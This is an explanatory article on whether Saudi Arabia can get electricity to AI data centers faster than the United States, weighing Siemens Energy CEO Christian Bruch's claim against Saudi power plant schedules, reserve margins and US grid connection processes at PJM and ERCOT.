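# Can Saudi Arabia power AI data centers faster than the United States? The claim by Siemens Energy's CEO

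## What Bruch said, and how a data center gets its electricity

A data center is a building, or a group of buildings, full of computers that store data and run software for users elsewhere. The centers that train and run artificial intelligence need far more electricity than most older ones, and their owners want it soon because expensive chips earn nothing until they have power. A big AI data center may draw 100 megawatts (MW), and developers now announce campuses that need a gigawatt (GW) or more. One gigawatt is 1,000 MW, about the output of one large power station. The United States has more data centers than any other country. Siemens Energy's *Rechenzentren und Stromversorgung in den USA* (2026), a background paper on the power supply of American data centers, estimates that they use 3 to 4 percent of the country's electricity and could use 10 to 12 percent before the end of the decade.

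Utilities did not plan the American grid for customers of this kind, and other countries, including Saudi Arabia, see an opening. Humain, a state-backed AI company, is building much of Saudi Arabia's AI data center capacity. In October 2026 Christian Bruch, the chief executive of the German equipment maker Siemens Energy, said he thought the kingdom could get electricity to AI data centers faster than the United States. His claim concerns what the industry calls time to power, the time from a developer's request for electricity at a site to the day it is available there. Bruch calls it "speed to power".

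### The interview

Mohamed Fathi interviewed Bruch for Asharq Bloomberg, an Arabic-language business news service, at Siemens Energy's site in Dammam, on the Saudi Gulf coast, where the company is adding a transformer factory. The interview came out on 12 October 2026. The Saudi business daily Al-Eqtisadiah reported it under the title *السعودية قادرة على توفير الكهرباء للذكاء الاصطناعي أسرع من أمريكا* (2026), or "Saudi Arabia can supply electricity for AI faster than America". Asked whether the kingdom could supply AI data centers faster than America, Bruch answered, "yes, I think so".

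The English quotation is translated from Arabic, though Bruch may have originally spoken in English. The Arabic verb can mean either "I think" or "I believe", so the translation is weak evidence of exactly how confident he was. Still, his answer is plainly an opinion, and the headlines are firmer than what he said. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia can power AI data centers at faster pace than US* (2026) drops the "I think" from its summary and states that the kingdom "can deliver" power faster.

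Bruch's first reason was that Saudi Arabia has made great progress in developing its power system over the past several years. His second was that it adds capacity in a coordinated way, following a clear plan. He said the kingdom has set targets to 2030 and translated them into specific power needs, which lets suppliers carry out projects in phases and makes planning easier than in other countries. He called it a model of strategic infrastructure planning. That planning includes data centers. In *Saudi Arabia's Data Centre Expansion*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig points to a national data center strategy that the communications ministry launched in 2025.

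He also expected data center companies to find Saudi Arabia a suitable location, called its power cost very competitive, and said the United States would not always be the only destination. Asked about talks with Humain, he disclosed no agreement, but he expected many announcements of larger computing capacity in the kingdom. He said Siemens Energy supplies equipment, while others run the power plants and data centers.

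Neither newspaper gives a number for the comparison with the United States. The only figure in months that both report comes from Bruch's remark that starting a data center six months earlier or later can make a great difference. He was explaining why timing matters, not estimating the Saudi lead. He did not say how many months faster Saudi Arabia would be, for what size of site, or compared with which part of the United States, where hundreds of utilities and several regional grid operators each follow their own procedures.

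### The company, and the value of speed

Siemens Energy makes gas and steam turbines, generators, transformers and other grid equipment, and, through its subsidiary Siemens Gamesa, wind turbines. The engineering group Siemens spun it off in 2020. Siemens Energy estimates in its *Earnings Release Q4 FY 2025* that one-sixth of the world's electricity comes from plants that use its technology. It employed about 103,000 people and had revenue of €39.1 billion in fiscal 2025. Three years before the interview, quality problems in its wind business led to a loss of roughly €4 billion. In fiscal 2026 it made a record profit of €4.1 billion, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *4,1 Milliarden Euro* (2026), and its profit margin before special items more than doubled to 12.4 percent, according to Windkraft-Journal's *Alle Finanzziele erreicht* (2026). In July 2026 the company announced that it would become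 Omterra, as Reuters reported in *Siemens Energy to become 'Omterra' in rebrand launch*. Its licence for the Siemens name is temporary, as Bruch explained in the company's announcement. It has used the new name since December, according to the stock market report *Siemens Energy-Aktie* (2026).

Siemens Energy sells to both of the countries that Bruch compared. Oman Observer's *AI data centres drive Siemens Energy growth* (2026) attributes the company's record quarter that summer to gas turbines for American AI data centers and to power plant projects in the Middle East. Bruch therefore sees order books and delivery schedules on both sides, which few people do. He also has an interest in praising a good customer. Seven weeks after the interview, trend's *Siemens Energy erzielt Milliarden-Deal in Saudi-Arabien* (2026) reported a €1.4 billion Saudi framework contract for transformers and other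 grid components. But he has encouraged Germany too. DPA's *Siemens Energy chief warns Germany is lagging on data centres* (2026) reports his warning in June that the country risked falling behind in building data centers, with consequences for its prosperity.

The best source for Bruch's argument in his own English is *Speed to Power*, a spring 2026 episode of Columbia University's podcast Columbia Energy Exchange. He told the host, Jason Bordoff, that people in the energy business had always discussed sustainability, reliability and availability of supply. Now "speed has a value" too, he said, because how fast a country or company can deploy generating capacity helps to decide who leads in AI.

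Electricity buyers conventionally compare price and reliability. If speed also has value, a buyer may sensibly choose a more expensive or less efficient supply because it comes sooner. Bruch saw this happening in the United States, where developers were trying all sorts of ways to generate electricity as quickly as possible. Siemens Energy makes the stronger claim in its May 2026 background paper that the time gained currently justifies almost every other trade-off.

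Bruch acknowledged in the podcast that there are limits on speed. Manufacturers need new factories, contractors and raw materials, and someone has to pour the concrete foundations. He expected the industry to fall short in places for the next two to three years. He also repeatedly stressed the value of stable policy, mainly for offshore wind. He said investors immediately delayed their decisions when Germany began to debate changing its auction rules, and he praised Britain for keeping its framework predictable even when it changed policy. His praise of Saudi planning in October applies the same standard, which gives some reason to think he meant it, whatever his commercial interest. But his belief that stable plans speed up investment doesn't establish that a data center in Riyadh gets its power before one in Texas. Judging that requires following a single project from request to switch-on.

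### From the request to the switch

Suppose a developer owns an empty site and wants 100 MW there. That is the demand of roughly 42,000 Saudi homes, based on the figure in a Siemens Energy release, carried by Zawya, that 3.6 GW supplies around 1.5 million homes. Unlike homes, the data center will draw close to its full demand at nearly every hour. If it drew 100 MW for all 8,760 hours of a year, it would use 876,000 megawatt-hours.

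Cooling uses part of the 100 MW, and more in a hot climate. Lighting and electrical losses take a little too. The rest, which powers the computers, is called the IT load. If cooling, lighting and losses take 20 MW, the IT load is 80 MW. Companies sometimes announce a project's total power and sometimes its IT load, so two "100 MW" data centers can differ by a quarter or more in how much power they draw from the grid.

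The developer first asks the local utility or grid operator for a grid connection, which consists of the lines, substations and legal agreement that let a site draw power from the public network. The request states where the site is, how much power it needs and by what date. It usually joins a connection queue, the list of projects waiting for the grid operator to study and approve them. Power plants and large consumers wait in different queues, which people often confuse. When Bruch said in the podcast that thousands of gigawatts of capacity were waiting for a grid connection, he probably meant power plants, so the figure is of little use in estimating how long a data center waits.

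The next step is the grid study, in which engineers add the new demand to a computer model of the network. They check the voltage, whether any line or transformer would overload on the hottest afternoon of the year, and whether the network would still hold if the most important nearby line failed at that moment. AI data centers are harder to plan for than ordinary factories because their demand can swing quickly, and Siemens Energy's paper lists large, volatile loads as a risk to grid stability. The study produces a list of the equipment the grid needs before it can serve the site, with a cost and a date. Engineers assume that the projects ahead in the queue will go forward, so if one withdraws, they may have to redo part of the work.

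The developer and the utility then negotiate an agreement that settles who pays for the new equipment, how many megawatts the site may draw in each year, and whether the utility may cut the supply in an emergency. Payments and equipment orders begin once the agreement is signed. The signing date affects the schedule because many utilities will not spend heavily on one customer before then.

Power plants must also generate the electricity, and existing ones can do so if they have enough spare capacity. The usual measure of spare capacity is the reserve margin, the percentage by which available generating capacity exceeds the year's highest demand. A hypothetical country with 115 GW of available capacity and a peak demand of 100 GW has a reserve margin of 15 percent. A 100 MW data center would lower it to 14.9 percent, a negligible change. A hundred such centers, or 10 GW, would lower it to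 4.5 percent, and the country would need new power plants long before that.

Transmission lines carry the electricity to the site at high voltage to reduce losses. For a given amount of power, a higher voltage needs less current, and the heat lost in a wire grows with the square of the current. Delivering 100 MW takes about 150 amperes at 380 kilovolts, the voltage of the main Saudi transmission network, and about 1,750 amperes at 33 kilovolts, so the same wire would lose over 130 times as much energy at the lower voltage. A site close to a strong line may need only a short spur, while another may need a new line across many properties, whose owners can object, and permits from several authorities before construction starts.

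The line ends at a substation, a fenced yard of switches, circuit breakers and protective devices. The most expensive item there is usually the large power transformer, a heavy, custom-built machine that changes voltage between power plants, transmission lines and large users. Most data center operators want at least one more transformer than they need, so that one failure doesn't shut the site down. Finally, crews test the protective equipment, energize the substation and let the site draw power, often in stages over some months. The time to power ends when electricity is available at the site, though computing may start later if the building, cooling or chips are late.

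### Which step sets the date

The request, the study and the agreement mostly follow one another. After the agreement, several kinds of work can go on at once: while a factory builds the transformer, other crews can build the line and the substation, and the developer can put up the data center itself. The total is therefore the sum of the early steps, plus the longest of the parallel ones, plus the time for testing:

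time to power = request + study + agreement + longest of (line, substation, transformer, new generation) + testing

The months in this table are made up to show the arithmetic. Both sites can draw on existing power plants.

| Step | Can begin | Site beside a strong substation | Site that needs a new line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | at once | 2 | 2 |
| Grid study | after the request | 10 | 10 |
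| Agreement | after the study | 4 | 4 |
| Transmission line | after the agreement | 6 | 40 |
| Substation | after the agreement | 16 | 16 |
| Transformer | after the agreement | 24 | 24 |
| Testing and switching on | after all the others | 2 | 2 |
| Time to power | | 42 | 58 |

The transformer determines when the first site gets power, and the line determines when the second does. If the utility had a suitable transformer in stock, the first site would have power after 34 months instead of 42. The second would still wait 58 months, because its line would take just as long to finish. A new power plant that took 36 months would push the first site back to 54 months and not affect the second. So a country can complete one step quickly and still not deliver power any sooner, if another step takes longer.

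The formula also shows how a plan like the one Bruch praised could save time. A utility that knows years ahead where demand will come can build the line and order the transformer before any developer asks. With both in place, the second site would need 34 months, 24 fewer than before, even if construction and manufacturing took just as long. The risk is that the customers never come and somebody has to pay for idle equipment. A state that owns the utility and backs the customer may find this risk easier to take than an American utility whose regulator will question the cost.

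In its paper, Siemens Energy attributes delays in the United States to grid connection and grid expansion, and expressly rules out construction times and a shortage of capital. According to estimates the company cites without naming their source, connections there sometimes take more than seven years, and up to about half of all projects are delayed or abandoned. The seven-year figure describes the slow cases and doesn't show how long a connection typically takes. Siemens Energy also has a commercial interest in this explanation, because it sells equipment for both remedies it discusses, more grid and more generation at the site. Still, the explanation fits what Bruch said in the podcast and supports the part of his October claim about American slowness. The paper doesn't cover how long the same steps take in Saudi Arabia.

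The same paper describes how American developers avoid the wait through on-site generation, which means building power plants at or beside a data center to supply it directly, with or without a grid connection. The developer then no longer depends on the utility's study or on a distant line, but does need a gas supply, an environmental permit, and a turbine, which requires a production slot (a reserved place in a manufacturer's schedule). A site without a grid connection also needs spare machines or batteries in case a turbine stops. Siemens Energy concedes that this arrangement is less efficient for the system as a whole, because the country pays for both the local plants and the grid they were meant to replace. Operators accept it because it is faster. In the longer run, the company expects many of these plants to join the public grid.

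On-site generation makes the two countries harder to compare. A developer facing a seven-year wait for the American grid could get power sooner if it can install turbines in two years. A fair comparison is therefore between the fastest practical routes to power in each country.

### Three meanings of "faster"

Bruch's "yes" could answer at least three different questions, and the two countries could easily divide the honors among them.

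A developer with a single site would ask how soon it can connect to existing capacity. That depends mainly on the study, the agreement, the last stretch of line and the transformer, while the reserve margin only has to be large enough. The size of the country hardly matters compared with the site's location, and a site beside a strong substation in a slow country may well get power sooner than a remote one in a fast country. Time to connect a single site is the most literal reading of the question Bruch answered, which was about supplying data centers, and it matches the definition of time to power.

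How soon a country can build new power plants is a separate question. The relevant plants here are gas plants, which can start in two stages. In simple cycle, a gas turbine runs alone. In combined cycle, the plant adds a steam turbine that uses the gas turbine's waste heat, which yields more electricity from the same fuel but takes longer to build. In March 2025, Siemens Energy announced a $1.6 billion contract to supply the main equipment for two Saudi plants, Rumah 2 and Nairyah 2, which together are to provide 3.6 GW. Al-Eqtisadiah reports that the schedule at the time had both plants joining the grid in simple cycle in 2027, 22 to 33 months after the announcement, and running in combined cycle a year later.

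These are planned dates for contracted plants, and they won't be confirmed until the plants are running. The count starts when the supplier announced its contract, so it leaves out any time the Saudi authorities had already spent on planning and tendering. The electricity will also go to the national grid, where any data center will compete for it with homes and factories. The figure therefore isn't directly comparable to an American connection time. Yet Bruch's reasons fit this second reading best, because a clear plan, targets to 2030 and work in phases all help a supplier deliver power plants. An equipment maker is less well placed to know whether they also shorten the study and agreement for a particular data center.

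A third way to read the claim is to ask which country adds the most gigawatts for data centers each year. A country can lead on this measure even if each of its projects takes longer. If a large country starts a hundred 100 MW projects every year and each takes five years, it adds 10 GW a year once the first ones finish. A small country that starts ten such projects a year and finishes each in two years adds 1 GW a year. Developers in the small country get power three years sooner, but the large country adds ten times as much. When Bruch told Bordoff that speed of deployment would help decide who dominates AI, he was closer to this third reading, because dominance depends on the total. Saudi Arabia could therefore be the faster place to build a data center and still fall further behind the United States in total capacity every year.

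## The case for Saudi Arabia: one plan and capacity ordered in advance

The plan that Bruch praised comes from a handful of state bodies. The energy ministry sets the national targets. Much of the current construction is driven by its target of generating half of the country's electricity from renewable sources and half from natural gas by 2030. This would end the use of oil in power stations, many of which still burn it. A single state company, the Saudi Power Procurement Company, contracts for the plants. *Saudi's new energy moment* (Halabi and Itayim, 2025) describes how this "principal buyer" obtains fuel from the state oil company Saudi Aramco, holds tenders for gas and renewable plants, buys their electricity and sells it to distributors. Private developers, often with foreign partners, finance and own the new plants.

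The grid also belongs largely to one company. Saudi Energy, formerly the Saudi Electricity Company, distributes about 97 percent of the country's power, according to the energy newsletter MEES, and its subsidiary National Grid SA runs the high-voltage lines and substations. Saudi Energy is also the largest generator, producing more than 57 percent of Saudi electricity in 2025, according to Alriyadh Daily's *Saudi Energy Reports Highest-Ever Operating Revenues of SAR102.2 Billion*. The Saudi Electricity Regulatory Authority licenses the company and oversees what it may earn on its network. The company's revenue grows with the approved value of that network, which gives it, like regulated utilities elsewhere, a reason to build early. Arab News' *Saudi Energy’s 9-month profit rises 4.3% to $3.2bn* (2026) reports that this value rose 16.6 percent in a year, to 278.8 billion riyals (about $74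 billion).

A developer therefore deals with one grid company. It also has one government contact, an AI Office that the communications ministry (MCIT) has set up for data center investors. The office's brochure, *KSA's National Service Catalogue for AI Data Centers* (MCIT, 2026), promises land within two months of a request and a building permit two months after the developer submits a masterplan. It puts the time to market, "including full-scale grid connection", at less than 27 to 30 months. Another page gives 10 to 24 months, without explaining the difference. These are sales promises, and the catalogue names no project that has met them. They are plausible only if the power plants and most of the grid already exist when the developer applies.

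### Following one gas plant

Taiba 2, in the west of the country, and its twin Qassim 2, in the center, show how the state tries to arrange that. The ministry wanted gas plants to meet growing demand and replace old oil-fired ones, and the state buyer put these two out to tender. MEED's *Siemens Energy confirms $1.5bn Saudi power deal* (2024) reports that a team led by the Saudi company Al-Jomaih Energy & Water, with France's EDF as a partner, won the tender in 2023 and signed a contract that November to sell the plants' electricity to the state buyer for 25 years.

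In that contract, the state promised to buy electricity for 25 years, so the developer can borrow against the promise and order equipment. In a competitive market, a developer and its banks have to guess what electricity will sell for in 2040. The team hired a main contractor, China Energy International Group, which ordered the turbines. Siemens Energy confirmed the order in June 2024, seven months after the purchase contract. MEED's *Taiba 2 and Qassim 2 reach $3.9bn financial close* records the $3.9 billion financing that followed. The purchase contract covers 1,800 MW at each site, but Siemens Energy puts the output of its machines at about 2,000 MW per site, so published totals for the two vary between 3.6 and 4 GW.

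The last step is the connection to the grid. At the next pair of plants, Rumah 2 and Nairyah 2, the developers are responsible for the permits and the link to the grid substation, according to Clifford Chance (2025), the law firm that advised them. The state buyer has tendered a plant of known size and location, so the grid company has years to prepare the substation.

Taiba 2 and Qassim 2 were due to start in simple cycle in 2026, 26 to 37 months after the purchase contract. The interval is the same for the second pair. *Nawras Power*, a MEED Projects database entry on Nairyah 2, dates the project's award to November 2024, four months before Siemens Energy announced its order. The project's first power is due in 2027.

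Two to three years is not especially quick for a gas plant, but Saudi Arabia starts the process before a data center developer asks for power. A company that asks for power in 2027 could draw on a plant that the state contracted for in 2023. The government has even reserved turbines for plants it has yet to build. Halabi and Itayim quote the energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, as saying that the kingdom had bought its gas turbines through 2028.

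### Whether the dates are holding

The best evidence comes from two earlier power plants, Taiba 1 and Qassim 1, of about 2 GW each. Saudi Energy part-owns both.

| Plants | Purchase contract or award | Simple cycle due | Combined cycle due | Latest known progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiba 1 and Qassim 1 | 2023 | third quarter of 2026 | 2027 | passed reliability tests in the second quarter of 2026 |
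| Taiba 2 and Qassim 2 | November 2023 | 2026 | 2027 | financed in 2024, under construction |
| Rumah 2 and Nairyah 2 | November 2024 | 2027 | 2028 | Nairyah 2 about 26 percent complete in January 2026 |

In March 2026 MEES reported that the contractor, China's Sepco-III, had fired the first gas turbines at Taiba 1 and Qassim 1, with commercial operation due in 2027. In August, Saudi Energy's *H1 2026 Earnings Release* (2026) reported that the "Taiba and Qassim" plants had passed their reliability tests, and forecast a first stage of commercial operation in the third quarter. The company must mean Taiba 1 and Qassim 1, since it has no stake in the second pair. If that forecast held, these plants went from contract to first power in roughly three years, close to the schedule planned for the later plants.

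With less than four weeks of 2026 left, it is not publicly clear whether Taiba 2 and Qassim 2 have met their own 2026 date. The two pairs got their contracts in the same year, so Taiba 2 and Qassim 2 could plausibly start around now, but they could also slip into 2027. For Nairyah 2, MEED Projects still listed completion in April 2028 when it last updated its entry, in January 2026. At that point, 14 of the project's 41 months had passed, about a third of the time, and about a quarter of the work was done. Large construction jobs usually start slowly, so this doesn't point to a delay, but it's too early to say the project is on schedule.

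Expanding an existing plant can be faster. Saudi Energy signed a 25-year contract for the expansion of its Rabigh 1 plant in January 2026 and expects the new capacity to start operating in the second quarter of 2027, 15 to 17 months later. This date is also a forecast, and work may have begun before the signing.

The record supports Bruch's account of the Saudi method better than it supports any particular date. The state signs contracts to meet its targets and construction follows, and at least one pair of plants has come close to running on a schedule of about three years. None of the four plants in Siemens Energy's two orders has a publicly confirmed start.

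### Running capacity and targets for 2030

The gas plants are part of a much larger programme, whose headline figures mix plants that run with plants that exist only on paper.

| | Running in mid-2026 | Contracted or in development | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas plants | 56.9 GW (Saudi Energy's own plants only) | 23.4 GW of new gas plants (Saudi Energy's projects only) | half of all electricity from gas by 2030, none from oil |
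| Solar and wind | 17.8 GW | most of the 24.4 GW contracted in 2025 | 130 GW by 2030 |
| Batteries | 18 GWh | 8 GWh contracted in August 2026 | 22 GWh by the end of 2026, about 48 GWh by 2030 |

The running capacity comes from Saudi Energy's release. The middle column needs care because the release describes the 23.4 GW as gas projects "under development" on one page and as a portfolio "under construction" that includes renewable plants and storage on another. Some of these projects may be far from starting construction. The 24.4 GW in the row below comes from Saudi Gulf Projects' *Saudi Arabia Sets New Benchmark with 24.4 GW of Power Purchase Agreements* (2026), which presents the contracts as solar and wind. But the largest on its list, the 3,010 MW Hajar project, appears to be the expansion of the Qurayyah gas plant, which has the same capacity in Saudi Energy's results.

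The kingdom has moved fastest on solar. It had 3 GW of renewable capacity in 2020, 12.3 GW at the end of 2025 and 17.8 GW six months later. In a speech that Zawya reported, Nasser Al-Qahtani, the assistant minister for electricity, gave a target of about 20 GW for the end of 2026, which looks within reach. The 2030 target of 130 GW looks out of reach, because the country would have to add about 25 GW a year from mid-2026, more than twice its pace in the first half of the year. The consultancy GlobalData expects about 74 GW, according to TaiyangNews' *GlobalData*, and Saudi Energy reports that it has prepared the grid for 81.7 GW. Renewable plants generated 24.7 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) in 2025, which MEES puts at just over 5 percent of the total, so a rise to 50 percent in five years is hard to believe.

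This weakens Bruch's picture of targets that the state has translated into specific needs, though less than it may seem. If the solar plants come late, the country will burn more gas and oil than it wanted and produce more emissions. But a data center that needs power on an August evening depends on gas plants and batteries, where the numbers are more modest and the contracts firmer. Saudi Energy increased its connected battery capacity from 8 to 18 gigawatt-hours (GWh) in the second quarter of 2026. The 18 GWh can supply 4.5 GW for four hours. The state buyer signed for another 2 GW of four-hour batteries in August, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia signs $1.16bn battery storage deals for 2 GW* (2026). Chambers' *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026* (2026) describes a further tender for 12 GWh and an ambition of about 48 GWh by 2030.

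### Spare power outside summer

Air conditioning dominates Saudi electricity demand, so demand peaks in summer and the country needs enough power plants for the hottest hours. The 2025 peak was 77.1 GW, 3 percent higher than the year before. Saudi Energy's grid delivered 349 TWh that year, according to MEES, an average of about 40 GW. Power plants had to generate more than that because lines lose some of the power, but even an average of 47 GW would be about 30 GW below the peak.

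Not all of that 30 GW gap is spare capacity. The average includes summer nights as well as winter days. Power stations also need repairs, which are best done when it's cool. Saudi Energy reports that its plants were available 87.1 percent of the time in the first half of 2026, compared with a record 99 percent in the summer of 2025. That means about 7 GW of its 56.9 GW fleet was out of service on average in the first half of 2026. Some of the idle plants are also old oil-burning ones that the ministry wants to stop using.

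Still, the surplus can shorten a data center's wait. A site that connects in October can run until about May on plants built to meet August demand. The data center can therefore open even if a new gas plant is a few months late, provided the plant is ready by the following summer.

The winter surplus cannot power the data center through that summer. A center that draws 1 GW in January draws at least as much in August, so the national peak rises by at least 1 GW. To keep a reserve margin of 15 percent, the country then needs about 1.15 GW of additional capacity, even if many plants stood idle in January. Batteries can reduce this need by covering a few hours each evening, and *AI and Energy* (Alshehri, AlFattani and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Riyadh energy institute KAPSARC, recommends moving flexible AI work to off-peak hours. But an owner who has paid for the chips will want to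 use them all year.

The official statistics that can be used to calculate Saudi Arabia's reserve margin are old. The General Authority for Statistics' *Electrical energy statistics 2020* gives 79.7 GW of available capacity against a peak of 62.3 GW, a comfortable margin of 28 percent. The peak has since grown by almost 15 GW. For 2024, the US International Trade Administration's *Saudi Arabia Country Commercial Guide* repeats a market research firm's capacity figure of 87.8 GW. With that year's peak of about 75 GW, this implies a margin of about 17 percent. That is adequate by grid planners' usual standards but not a large surplus, and the capacity figure may include solar plants, which produce nothing after dark.

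The ministry's catalogue lists "12.8 GW of available power capacity distributed across the grid" but doesn't define it. That amount is about 17 percent of the summer peak, or roughly the country's whole reserve. If the figure meant spare power at the peak, selling it all to data centers would leave nothing to cover the failure of a large plant. The figure makes more sense as the room that existing substations have for new customers, or as the surplus in cooler months. Either would help a developer connect quickly, but wouldn't mean that Saudi Arabia could run 12.8 GW of new data centers through next August.

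### How much of the new capacity is already taken

The most serious objection to the Saudi case is that the state ordered these plants for customers other than data centers. When Siemens Energy announced the order for Taiba 2 and Qassim 2, it said they would serve a growing population and economy and replace part of an aging fleet. It said Rumah 2 and Nairyah 2 would replace old oil-fired stations. If 3.6 GW of new gas plants replaces 3.6 GW of old plants, the country saves fuel and cuts emissions but gains no capacity for data centers.

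The planners of 2023 also could not have foreseen today's data center target. It more than doubled in less than a year, from 1.3 GW by 2030 in Alshehri and colleagues (December 2025) to 3 GW in the August 2026 catalogue. Most of the power plants that will be running by 2028 were already under contract when the target rose.

According to the newest estimate, in *Saudi Arabia’s AI race puts power infrastructure to the test* (Al-Kinani, 2026), published by Arab News on 5 December, data centers may require an additional 2.5 to 5 GW of generating capacity by 2030, depending on "several technological factors". Cooling, reserve capacity and the meaning of the 3 GW target could account for the entire range. The catalogue puts existing data centers at about 470 MW, so the target means roughly 2.5 GW of new ones. That matches the low end if the target counts all the power that the sites draw and the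 planners add no reserve. The high end is possible if the 3 GW is IT load. Alshehri and colleagues assume that total demand is 1.3 to 1.7 times the IT load, depending on how efficient the cooling is. At 1.7, the new centers would draw 4.3 GW, and a reserve of 15 percent brings the total to just under 5 GW. This is a reconstruction, and the estimate may rest on something else.

The KAPSARC study presents three cases for data center capacity in 2030: 1.05 GW if AI adds little, 2 GW if the projects already in permitting or early construction go ahead, and 4.1 GW if developers complete everything they had announced by mid-2025. The middle case would use about 20 TWh a year with conventional cooling, an average of 2.3 GW. The highest would use 42 TWh, an average of 4.8 GW, and take 11.6 percent of the country's electricity. The low end of the 2.5 to 5 GW estimate is therefore a little above the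 middle case, and the high end would require developers to complete every announced project. The study describes its lowest case as credible too, because announced data centers are often delayed or never built.

The programme has room for the data centers if peak demand keeps rising by 3 percent a year. At that rate, the peak will be about 12 GW higher in 2030 than in 2025. With a 15 percent reserve, that takes 14 GW of new capacity, and data centers bring the total to between 17 and 19 GW. Saudi Energy has 23.4 GW in development. The four plants with Siemens Energy turbines belong to other developers and add at least 7.2 GW, for a total of about 30 GW. On these assumptions, 11 GW or more of old plants could also close.

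The old plants may not all have to close. Halabi and Itayim write that the country is converting or retiring 23 GW of oil-fired capacity, and Saudi Energy reports that it is converting 22.3 GW to gas. A converted plant still counts toward meeting peak summer demand. If conversion covers nearly all of the old fleet, the country will lose less capacity than the announcements about "replacing" oil plants imply, and the objection is much weaker.

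This result depends heavily on how fast peak demand grows. If the peak rose by 5 percent a year instead of 3, cities and industry would need about 24 GW by 2030, and data centers would raise the total to between 27 and 30 GW. Almost every project would have to finish on time, and the country could close very few old plants. Both rates are plausible, since electricity sales rose by 8 percent in 2025 but stayed flat in the first half of 2026, when industry used less. On balance, the national figures support Bruch's claim, at least for the 3 GW the government is aiming for.

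Enough capacity nationally does not guarantee that a particular site can be connected, however. Almost four-fifths of Saudi data center capacity is in or around Riyadh and Dammam, according to Alshehri and colleagues, who warn of local bottlenecks. A commentary in MEES argues that AI campuses in congested cities would trigger slow, expensive upgrades. It also raises the question of whether the public plans count AI demand explicitly or assume that general growth will absorb it. The answer is unclear even in the Saudi press. According to the headline of Joudah's *Saudi Arabia upgrading 50% of power grid as demand climbs* (2026), half of the grid is being upgraded, but according to the summary below it, about half of the upgrade is for data centers and AI. Only the second claim would show that the plans count AI demand explicitly.

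The government's remedy is to steer developers to five clusters of land near power and water. At those sites, the pace of grid construction matters more than the number of power plants. Saudi Energy energized 49 new high-voltage substations and 131 transformers in the first half of 2026. It had 1,364 substations by June, 76 more than a year before. That pace is fast enough to reach the 1,650 planned for 2030, according to the KAPSARC study. Power lines are behind schedule. The network grew by 4,300 kilometers in the same year, to 108,000, and the plan is for 160,000. At that rate, it would be more than 30,000 kilometers short at the end of the decade. A data center that needs a long new line would therefore depend on construction that is running late.

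## The case for the United States: slow grid connections and the ways around them

Bruch is largely right about the American grid. The United States has no national grid plan and no single grid company. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale electricity sales, while state commissions regulate what customers pay. Regional grid operators run the networks, most of which cross state lines, and utilities own the wires and deal with customers. The developer of a large data center may need decisions from all of them and from the county or town where it would be built.

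Ordinary grid connections are therefore slow, and the case for the United States depends on the alternatives. A developer can generate electricity on site, build next to a power plant, or accept a connection that the grid operator may interrupt.

### How PJM connects a data center

PJM Interconnection, the country's largest grid operator, covers the mid-Atlantic and part of the Midwest and has no connection queue for large consumers. A data center applies to its local utility, and PJM learns of the project mainly through the utility's demand forecast. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests* (2026) describes how PJM reviews these forecasts each year. In September 2026, 12 utilities presented the large new customers they expected. PJM then decides how much of this demand to add to its long-term forecast, which guides the planning of lines and power plants.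 For demand expected in the next few years, it looks for firm commitments, such as a service or construction contract. Utilities must also ask each customer whether it has made the same request elsewhere, because developers often apply in several places and build in one.

Under this system, a site beside a strong substation can move quickly if its own utility does. The system also leaves the region without a common list from which to calculate an average wait. The closest to an official figure is two years, which PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (2026) gives as the time for studying new power plants and transmission service for large consumers. This is only a rough guide to a data center's wait because it covers plants as well as consumers. It also excludes the construction of lines and substations, which follows the study.

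Still, the figure makes the long waits believable. In the made-up example of a site that needs a new line, the grid study took 10 of the 58 months. A two-year study would raise the total to 72 months, or six years. Siemens Energy put the slow cases at more than seven years.

PJM is also short of power plants. It holds auctions that pay plants in advance to be available when demand peaks, and the latest one before June 2026 fell 6.6 GW short of what the region needed, according to the advocacy group Power for Tomorrow. A data center in PJM could have a finished substation and still lack enough generation on the hottest days. In July, PJM (2026) told FERC that it was developing an emergency purchase of capacity and rules for serving customers while capacity is short. Saudi Arabia's practice of ordering plants years ahead seems to be an advantage here.

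### How Texas connects one

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid in most of the state. That grid has few links to neighboring grids and lies largely outside FERC's authority, so Texas can change its connection rules without federal approval, as it did in 2026.

ERCOT used to study large consumers one at a time. Each new project could invalidate the studies of others that were further along, which engineers then had to repeat. Suppose an area has room for 150 MW and three developers each want 100 MW there. Each project fits alone, but no two fit together. In June 2026 the Public Utility Commission of Texas approved a different method. Engineers now study all eligible projects of 75 MW or more as one batch and divide the available capacity among them (ERCOT, 2026).

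In the first group, called Batch Zero, projects with enough completed studies keep the capacity they were already given. Others enter the joint study and may receive all the capacity they asked for, part of it, or nothing until a later batch. Developers must then post financial security and prove that they control their land. ERCOT planned to collect documents by 10 July 2026, tell developers how much capacity they will get in spring 2027, and publish a final transmission plan that fall. That means at least 14 months of study before anyone builds the new lines. Developers who missed Batch Zero can apply for Batch 1 from summer 2027. If that batch takes as long, its transmission plan will come out in fall 2028, nearly two years from now.

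The batch method handles a queue that is a poor guide to what developers will build. The figures below are from Utility Dive's *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December* (2026).

| Texas projects in August 2026 | Size | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| All requests in the queue | about 474 GW, roughly 90 percent of it data centers | requested, many of them speculative or duplicates |
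| Data centers in Batch Zero | about 300 sites of 75 MW or more | awaiting an audit and the joint study |
| Medium-sized data centers and cryptocurrency sites | 157 sites, almost 8.8 GW | expected, with no common date |
| Large consumers at the last step | 17 sites, 6.6 GW | awaiting approval to switch on |

The requests total more than five times ERCOT's record demand of 85.5 GW. The 17 sites in the last row are a better measure of near-term demand, though even these will need about five years to reach their full 6.6 GW.

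### The Texas pause

On 3 August 2026, six weeks after the commission approved Batch Zero, Governor Greg Abbott halted new data center connections until the state had audited every project in the queue. Developers must disclose their owners, finances, water use and effects on the community, and those who don't may lose access to the grid, as Patel reported in *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026). The order also applied to the 17 sites, even though they had passed every technical check and expected to start before the end of the year.

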